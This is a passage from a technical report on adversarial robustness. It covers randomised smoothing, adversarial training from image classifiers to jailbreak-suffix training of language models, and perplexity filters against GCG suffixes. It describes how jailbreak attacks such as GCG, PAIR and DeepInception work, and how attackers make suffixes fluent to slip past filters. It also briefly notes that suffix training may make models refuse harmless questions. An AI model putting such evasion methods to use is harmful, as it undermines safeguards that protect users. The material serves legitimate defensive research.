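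The team built this into a defence called PixelDP. For ImageNet, they put the noise in a small network placed in front of a ready-made classifier. They reported certified accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly with a certificate covering at least a given distance. PixelDP reached 59% at a straight-line (ℓ₂) distance of 0.09, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%.

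### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that PixelDP was more robust than its certificate stated, and proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise. They start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

In other words, g adds a fresh draw of bell-curve noise to every pixel value, asks f for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The noise level σ is the same for every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change to x smaller than the radius R can alter the label that g returns, where

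R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may now land where f gives the other label. Cohen and colleagues asked which f would lose the most votes, given only that the winning label had probability p_A before the move. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Against that classifier, the winning label's probability falls to

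Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula for R gives the same value. The argument makes no assumption about how f works, so f can be a neural network of any size.

Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

This guarantees that no attack, known or future, can change the smoothed classifier's label by altering the image by less than 0.64 in straight-line distance. It does not guarantee that the label is correct, and it does not cover f on its own, which may still be easy to fool.

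### Certified accuracy in 2019 and 2025

Cohen and colleagues trained a standard network on noisy ImageNet images and smoothed it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compared several recent methods on the same dataset. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius that both teams reported.

| Radius (ℓ₂) | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best result in Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
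|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 25.2% |

The 2025 figures for 0.5 and 1.0 come from a method published in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). It adds the noise, removes most of it with a diffusion model (the type of network used to generate images), and passes the result to a classifier. Both networks were available off the shelf. The theorem places no conditions on f, so researchers could improve the certificates by substituting better networks without changing the mathematics.

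Some newer claims are harder to judge. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a simplified, locally linear model of the network. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ₁ radius of 3.0 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. This result is a certificate only if the simplification never overstates the real network's robustness. The improvement is large enough that the claim deserves the suspicion Tramèr applied to detectors.

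### Small radii, slow sampling and one measure of distance

A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or 100 values by 16 steps each. Spread evenly over every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture, the change is less than half a step per value. The attack on random resizing could change each value by about 8 steps, which on a 299 by 299 picture allows a straight-line distance of about 16, or 25 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not cover the threat model that random resizing was claimed to withstand.

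More noise gives larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. With the 2022 recipe, Sun and colleagues found that doubling the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1.0 cut accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 74.4% to 56.0%. Their remedy is to choose σ for each image with a second smoothed network, whose choice also needs a certificate. On ImageNet, this method certified 17.0% of images at radius 2.0, where the low-noise version certified none, but it did slightly worse than that version at every smaller radius they tested.

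Computing the certificate is slow because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to find a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, so they certified only 500 of them. An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can make the classifier give no answer more often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

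The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the largest certifiable radius at that 0.1% error rate is σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). For 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 1.6, so the low-noise version in Sun and colleagues' tests certified nothing at 2.0. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by building a network whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate. It reports an 8% improvement over earlier networks of that kind on ImageNet at radius 1.

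The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels and can easily exceed the radius, although a person would hardly notice. The limit on pixel changes is itself an artefact, so smoothing's guarantee is permanent but covers only attacks that stay within that limit.

Randomised smoothing is a lasting idea if judged by reuse, and researchers have extended it to some of those other attacks. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotated and shifted images, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and teams of reinforcement-learning agents. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to network traffic, and SmoothLLM takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt.

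### Did the broken defences lead to the certificate?

Lecuyer and colleagues call earlier defences based on randomisation "closest in method" to their own and say their work formalises them. In their view, the designers of those defences had no principled way to decide where to add noise or how much, and some added too little. Differential privacy gave Lecuyer and colleagues a way to decide both. They present the link between privacy and robustness as their first contribution, and describe their approach as a new direction for certified defences.

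The failure of the ICLR defences probably did not inspire PixelDP, because the PixelDP paper and the study that broke those defences both appeared in February 2018. The study did influence how Lecuyer and colleagues tested their system. They averaged gradients over 20 draws of noise when attacking it, and checked for three of the symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

The first proof used differential privacy, but the 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues doesn't need it, so they dropped the original name, PixelDP. They based their proof on a classical result about statistical tests. A proof that came between these two used information theory. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) compares these approaches and finds that worst-case analysis, which Cohen and colleagues used, has performed best. Some researchers still use differential privacy, as in *Adaptive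 Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

The noise layers of Liu and colleagues and the vote of Cao and Gong are the closest predecessors of the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues cite both as similar techniques without guarantees, and neither was among the seven ICLR defences with obfuscated gradients. JPEG compression, quilting and random resizing have no role in either proof. The diffusion model in the 2022 method resembles PixelDefend, since both clean an image with a generative model. But the certificate comes from the vote, and a model that cleaned poorly would only reduce the certified radius.

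The vote over noisy copies was used as a heuristic before anyone had a proof, and the proof came from outside the study of adversarial images. It is unclear from the papers whether Lecuyer and colleagues would have found the proof without the earlier heuristics. Cao and Gong had justified their vote with an artefact, the tendency of known adversarial images to lie close to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues instead bound how far any small change can shift the vote, wherever the attacker's image lies.

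## Adversarial training, from one image attack to suffixes

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples while a model is learning and teaching the model to answer them correctly. It is a clearer example than random noise of a weak defence leading to a lasting idea, because the researchers who improved it openly built on the early version. That version trained image classifiers on the output of one crude attack, and the resulting networks often resisted few other attacks. A stronger version followed in 2017, and researchers now use the same approach to train language models.

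### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples, but their attack was too slow to run throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a much faster one. They argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the average size of a weight is m. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the sum by

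ε · m · n

Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the total change grows with the number of pixels, so changes that are each invisible can add up to a large one.

In a neural network, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack needs one gradient computation.

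Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x′, y)

They recomputed x′ as the network changed. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. Adversarial training also slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

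Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error when an adversary perturbs the data, which is close to how researchers understand it today. But FGSM finds the worst case only when the model is linear, and they measured robustness mainly with the same attack they had used in training.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on FGSM images from ImageNet. The network labelled 76.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of the attacked ones, depending on the budget. This was strange because a working attack should not make images easier to classify.

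Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the change carries information about the label. A network can learn to classify images by that pattern instead of by their content. The pattern is an artefact, since other attacks succeed without it. They found that the effect disappeared when the attack took many steps, or when it ignored the correct label and targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

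Training with the least-likely label gave more believable figures. Against that one-step attack, with pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Against the same attack run in many small steps, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes their explanation of label leaking. It reports the effect even when the attack does not use the true label, and suggests that one-step training changes the loss near each image, so a small step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

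*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a fuller account. One-step training trains a network to have a low loss on one-step adversarial images. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient points in a useless direction. The second outcome, called gradient masking, is a form of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later found in other defences.

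They tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. Its error rate was 26.6% under the one-step attack and rose to 64.8% when they took a small random step before computing the gradient. Images made to fool a different, undefended network fooled this one 36.3% of the time, more often than the one-step attack that used its own gradients. Its gradients also produced weaker attacks on another network, which was undefended and mislabelled 36.4% of the images made with them, compared with 43.8% of those made from a second undefended network.

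This last result rules out simple memorisation. If the trained network had only learned to recognise one-step perturbations, those computed on it would still have fooled other networks as often as before. Training had instead changed the network so that the attack produced weaker perturbations when run on it. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective through behaviour that its designer did not want.

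Their remedy was to add adversarial images made against other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network in training could not affect those networks' gradients. For their larger network, the worst error rate across 20 transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network won the first round of the 2017 NIPS contest, and Xie and colleagues later placed their random resizing in front of it. An attacker with full access could still defeat it.

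### The worst case within a threat model

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating what the attacker may do. They collected every permitted perturbation δ in a set S, such as all changes of at most 8 steps to each pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, and trained the network to solve

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

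The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under that perturbation. FGSM training fits the same formula, approximating the inner maximisation with one linear step. Because the formula is not tied to a particular attack, a defender can replace a weak attack with a stronger one without changing the objective.

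If the inner maximum is small, no attack within S can succeed. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that starts from a random point in S and takes repeated small steps within the budget. They ran the attack again on each batch of training images and updated the network on the perturbed images.

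Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the true worst point gives a correct direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst point, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

To test the approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. This is good evidence but not a proof, so adversarial training provides no certificate like the one from randomised smoothing.

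Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from the 1930s and 1940s, and note that two earlier papers had applied it to adversarial examples with one-step attacks. One of those papers reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that such an attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey. Carlini raised the same objection against Sabre seven years later.

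"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" added a much stronger attack, PGD, to the training loop and used networks large enough to learn from it. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

Their best CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight points. These figures have held up better than most from that period. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two adversarially trained defences in their 2018 study.

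Kurakin and colleagues had earlier tried training on many-step attacks, but they saw no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues made this training work within a year, although on much smaller images.

The problem was still defined in terms of a budget. Their MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the amount used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when changes were slightly larger. The network may be much weaker against an attacker who can exceed the budget or make a kind of change that S leaves out.

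### One-step training works after all

Each PGD step requires another gradient, which makes training many times slower. Mądry and colleagues' code took about 83 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network on the hardware used in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

A 2019 method called "free" adversarial training had reduced the computation needed by using the same gradient calculation to update both the network and the perturbation. Wong and colleagues noticed that it closely resembled the discredited FGSM training. One difference was that free training started each perturbation from the one left over from the previous batch of images. That perturbation had nothing to do with the new images, so they guessed that the benefit came from not starting at zero.

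They therefore picked a random starting value for each pixel and took one step of size α:

δ₀ ~ Uniform(−ε, ε)

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The clip function changes any value outside the budget to the nearest value within it. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where all the networks used the same fast-training techniques. The test attack ran PGD for 50 steps from ten random starts.

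| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero, α = ε | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

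Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as just as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% from 2017, but PGD training was 4.6 points better when it used the same fast schedule.

Because gradient masking had misled people about one-step training before, they also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact method that covers every permitted perturbation. At a budget of 0.1, it verified 96.8% accuracy for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. No later attack within that budget can lower those figures. The exact method was too slow for larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 results rely on PGD attacks alone.

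The start and the step size matter so much because they determine which perturbations the network trains on. A step of size ε from zero always changes a pixel by +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on a value in between. With a random start, a pixel that begins at −0.5ε and moves up by ε ends at 0.5ε, while one that begins at 0.3ε would pass the limit and is clipped to ε. The training images then include intermediate values. A step of 2ε removes them again, because it takes every pixel to +ε or −ε wherever the pixel began.

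Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to span the whole threat model. In this report's terms, FGSM's all-or-nothing change to each pixel was an artefact, and the random start stopped the network from fitting it.

Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting: during training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. A start at zero, an oversized step, some learning-rate schedules or too many passes through the data can cause it. They caught it by periodically running PGD on a few training images and stopping when accuracy fell. Early stopping raised the zero-start network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 38.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 71.1%. So even the original method had passed through a fairly robust stage, which anyone who tested only the finished network would have missed.

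Tramèr and colleagues had come close in 2017, when they trained an MNIST network with their own random step. It scored over 90% against attacks that used this step but only 18.0% against PGD. Wong and colleagues blame the limited randomness of the step. If the random step moves each pixel by exactly half the budget and the gradient step moves it by the other half, the pixel changes by 0, +ε or −ε in total, so training still misses the values in between.

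*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking in one-step training with large budgets, and avoids them on ImageNet by taking two steps. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead makes one-step training robust by adding loss terms that counter gradient masking.

The researchers who dismissed one-step training were right about the networks they tested but wrong to generalise from them to the whole method. They already had many-step attacks that could have revealed a successful version, so a lack of good tests does not explain the delay. Researchers took years to identify which detail caused the failure, and the clue came from a method designed only to save time.

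This favours Jain and colleagues' view that weak defences can be worth studying after they fail, though not every broken defence will be. FGSM training already had a sound objective but approximated it poorly, and the repair made the training examples more varied. JPEG compression has no comparable objective that a better implementation could achieve.

### From pixels to tokens

For a language model, the training examples are harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached, and the correct answer is a refusal. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the procedure in two parts. The attack is GCG's search for a suffix s that makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer to a harmful request x. Training then adjusts the model to minimise

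a · E[−log p_θ(y_refusal | x ⊕ s)] + (1 − a) · E[−log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The first term trains the model to refuse despite the suffix. The second uses ordinary requests x′ and good answers y′ to keep the model useful, and a sets the balance between the two terms.

This resembles the min-max objective used with images, where attacker and defender push the same loss in opposite directions. Here, however, the attacker raises the probability of one harmful answer and the defender raises the probability of a refusal, so a model can become more likely to refuse without every other harmful answer becoming less likely.

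The inner search also takes far more compute. GCG tries about 256,000 candidates for one suffix, and training needs fresh suffixes for many requests as the model changes. Jain and colleagues had tried adversarial training in 2023 without success. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG suffixes as part of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. According to Fu and colleagues, Mazeika's team stored partly optimised suffixes and continued from those instead of starting from scratch each time.

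Other teams avoid the search over tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In latent-space adversarial training, the attacker changes these numbers, or others deeper in the network. These values are continuous, like pixel values, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to this efficiency. But a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any text a user could type, so success against such perturbations does not directly measure resistance to real prompts.

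Perturbing a network's internal values is an idea as old as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on image classifiers in 2014, but some networks ended up with internal values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Like gradient masking, this lowered the training loss without making the network more robust to changes in its input.

### Training on short suffixes

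Longer suffixes tend to make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu and colleagues claim that a model trained on suffixes of length order √M can resist suffixes of length order M.

Fu and colleagues proved their result for a much simpler problem than answering requests. The prompt contains N worked examples, each with d input numbers x_i and an answer y_i = wᵀx_i, where w changes from task to task. It ends with a new input whose answer the model has to predict. To attack the model, they append M more worked examples and shift the inputs of each by a distance of at most ε. These extra examples represent the tokens of a suffix, and ε represents the limited vocabulary an attacker can choose from.

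If the model trains against M_train perturbed examples and then faces M_test of them, its average squared error under the worst attack (halved, by convention) is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the length of the suffix, and it is proportional to (√M_test / M_train)⁴. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender can keep this term unchanged by doubling the length used in training.

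The proof requires several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear steps.
- Training starts from specially chosen parameters and continues forever in infinitely small steps.
- Training minimises a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse.
- The suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and ε grows in proportion to √d.

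Even for this simple model, the bound omits constants, so a defender cannot use it to conclude that training on 11-token suffixes is enough to resist 120-token ones. The bound is also loose. A model that ignores the prompt and always answers zero has an error of ½Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs, whatever suffix is added. The full version of the bound is never below 2Tr(Λ). So the theorem limits how quickly the error can grow as suffixes get longer, but does not show that the trained model still solves the task. The formula for the trained parameters shows that longer training suffixes push the model's predictions towards zero, which makes the model less sensitive to all the examples in the prompt, including the clean ones.

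The experiments are stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against suffixes six times as long. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

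For GCG, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the theorem but does not establish the square root specifically, because many other formulas would also give a positive correlation if longer suffixes help the attacker at test time and the defender in training.

### Other suffix attacks and attacks without suffixes

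Fu and colleagues tested whether a defence against GCG suffixes generalises to longer GCG suffixes, to suffixes from other algorithms, and to prompts with no suffix.

Fu and colleagues tested the models against four suffix attacks that were not used in training. Two of them, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, almost never succeeded after training. For the other two, BEAST and GCQ, success rates followed the ratio of lengths on some models. On others, such as Llama-3-8B, they showed no clear relation to it but stayed at or below 50%. Fu and colleagues think that training on one attack may not prepare a model well for others, and suggest using several.

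The attacks without a suffix were PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, and DeepInception, which builds its prompts around fictional scenes. The table gives success rates for different lengths of training suffix.

| Attack | Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
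| DeepInception | Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes taught these models more than how to recognise suffixes, because it also made other attacks less successful. But against PAIR, most of the benefit came from training on the shortest suffixes, and longer ones brought no consistent further improvement. Each test used 100 requests, so differences of five or ten points could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues infer that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms.

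Another possibility is that training made the models more likely to refuse in general. It did make their ordinary answers worse, although they still won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Those comparisons measure the general quality of answers, so they might not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. PGD reliably breaks undefended image classifiers, so the 45.8% accuracy that adversarial training preserved against it in 2017 was meaningful evidence. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a defence, and are still weaker than people who write jailbreaks by hand. They conclude that current tests probably overestimate robustness.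 Fu and colleagues tested no attacks designed specifically to defeat suffix training.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested three defences trained on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign). They describe such training as based on the hope that varied attacks will prepare a model for unseen ones. Mądry and colleagues could define the set of permitted changes to an image in one line, then check whether PGD covered it well. Nobody has an equally simple definition of the prompts a jailbreaker might write, so a defender who trains against suffixes has solved the inner problem for only part of a set whose limits are unknown.

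## Perplexity filters against unreadable suffixes

A defender can also leave a language model as it is and reject suspicious prompts before the model answers them. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, which language models can measure because they assign a probability to every token they read. Soon after GCG appeared in 2023, two groups tested filters based on this idea. The filters stopped nearly all GCG suffixes, and one still worked fairly well against an attack designed to evade it, whereas detectors of adversarial images had failed against such attacks. But neither filter could stop a jailbreak written in ordinary language.

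### Measuring how unlikely a prompt is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a prompt x of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ_{t=1}^{n} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. The quantity −log p is large when a token is unexpected. Its unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 scores about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 8,000 scores about 9. It is often easier to work with the average score in nats, which is the logarithm of the perplexity.

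In fluent text, most tokens follow naturally from the ones before them. In a GCG suffix, most do not, so the suffix scores high.

Suppose a prompt contains 180 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats, followed by 20 suffix tokens that average 9. The average for the whole prompt is

(180 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 200 = 3.6

A filter that rejects prompts above 5 nats lets this one through, because the ordinary text lowers the average. With these figures, more than 40 ordinary tokens are enough to bring the average below 5. A windowed filter catches the suffix by splitting the prompt into short chunks and rejecting the whole prompt if any chunk scores too high. A ten-token chunk inside the suffix scores 9 however long the rest of the prompt is.

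### Two tests from 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received. The team set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that the requests alone would not trigger it. The windowed filter used ten-token chunks, and its limit was the highest perplexity of any chunk in AdvBench.

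Without a filter, the suffix attack's success rate ranged from 4% on ChatGLM-6B to 96% on Guanaco-7B. The basic filter let through 1% of the suffix prompts on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other models, and the windowed filter caught them all. The basic filter probably did so well because AdvBench requests are typically a single sentence, which is too short to dilute the suffix's high perplexity.

The team then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for judging how helpful a model is. On average, the basic filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate varied from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16.2% on Guanaco. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a suffix, the windowed filter would, at its average rate, flag about 890 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues called rejecting so many harmless prompts untenable, and suggested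 passing flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to look for malicious users.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of every prompt. Of the 1,407 attack prompts they generated with GCG, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except those that still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from.

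They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. Ordinary prompts tended to score high when they were very short or contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" is 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. That is above 1,000, roughly the best single limit Alon and Kamfonas could find.

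Harmless prompts with very high perplexity were often short, whereas a suffix makes a prompt longer. A classifier trained on both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and it balanced detections and false alarms better than perplexity alone.

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text, so no perplexity limit could have separated the two. Alon and Kamfonas reported this clearly and claimed only to detect machine-generated suffixes.

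### Paraphrasing, retokenisation and training

Jain and colleagues also tried three defences that don't reject any prompts. For the first, they asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt, hoping it would keep the request and lose the suffix. The second, retokenisation, randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing", which could break up the exact combination of tokens a suffix depends on. For the third, they added harmful requests written by people, paired with refusals, to a model's training data. They didn't train on GCG suffixes because generating enough of them would have taken too much computation.

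The table gives attack success rates. The retokenisation figures are for the setting that worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Defence | Model | No suffix, no defence | Suffix, no defence | Suffix and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Paraphrasing | Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| Retokenisation | Vicuna-7B | 6% | 79% | 52% |
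| Retokenisation | Guanaco-7B | 31% | 95% | 52% |
| Retokenisation | Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| Training | Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca obeyed nearly every harmful request anyway, so a defence against suffixes could do little to protect it. Paraphrasing also made the models perform about 10% worse on ordinary instructions. An attacker with full access to the paraphraser can attack it too. In a single example, Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, return all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They expected the attack to be harder without that access.

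Retokenisation helped less. Splitting up the tokens also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. The team suspected that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokenisation and are worse at refusing when it changes. The training defence reduced Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89% but made almost no difference when a suffix was present.

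### An attacker who knows about the filter

To test the perplexity filter against an informed attacker, Jain and colleagues changed GCG's objective to

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

L_target is GCG's usual loss, which is low when the model is likely to start complying. L_ppl is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner had used the same approach to defeat detectors of adversarial images.

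It worked much less well on text. With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, the suffix was hardly more effective than no suffix, and larger values of α weakened it further.

Jain and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of searching through discrete text. An attacker cannot adjust a suffix in tiny steps the way they can adjust pixel values. The suffix has only 20 tokens, and replacing any one of them can sharply change both losses.

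Requiring fluency makes the search even harder, because fluency depends on how tokens fit together. Changing one fluent phrase into another may take several replacements, with nonsense at every step in between. GCG replaces one token at a time, so it can easily get stuck before it reaches a better phrase.

A longer suffix doesn't necessarily help the attacker either. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, but GCG can't try any more of them with the same compute. This differs from attacks on images, where raising the limit on the perturbation can only help the attacker, because every smaller change is still allowed.

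Jain and colleagues found that shorter suffixes worked better for the attacker. With α = 0.1, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, compared with 32% for twenty-token suffixes. The ten-token suffixes also passed the windowed filter more often, at 32% compared with 17%, though the filter still caught most of them. The attacker improved on both measures by changing a single setting, so a more thorough attempt might have done better still.

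The team didn't claim the filter would last. They asked whether anyone could develop much stronger optimisers for text, and said such optimisers would make the security of language models more like that of image classifiers.

### Attacks that read as ordinary text

Researchers did build attacks that produce more natural text, as critics of artefact-based defences had predicted. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by repeatedly altering their sentences and paragraphs. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) says that low-perplexity attacks became more noteworthy because so many defences filtered out high-perplexity prompts.

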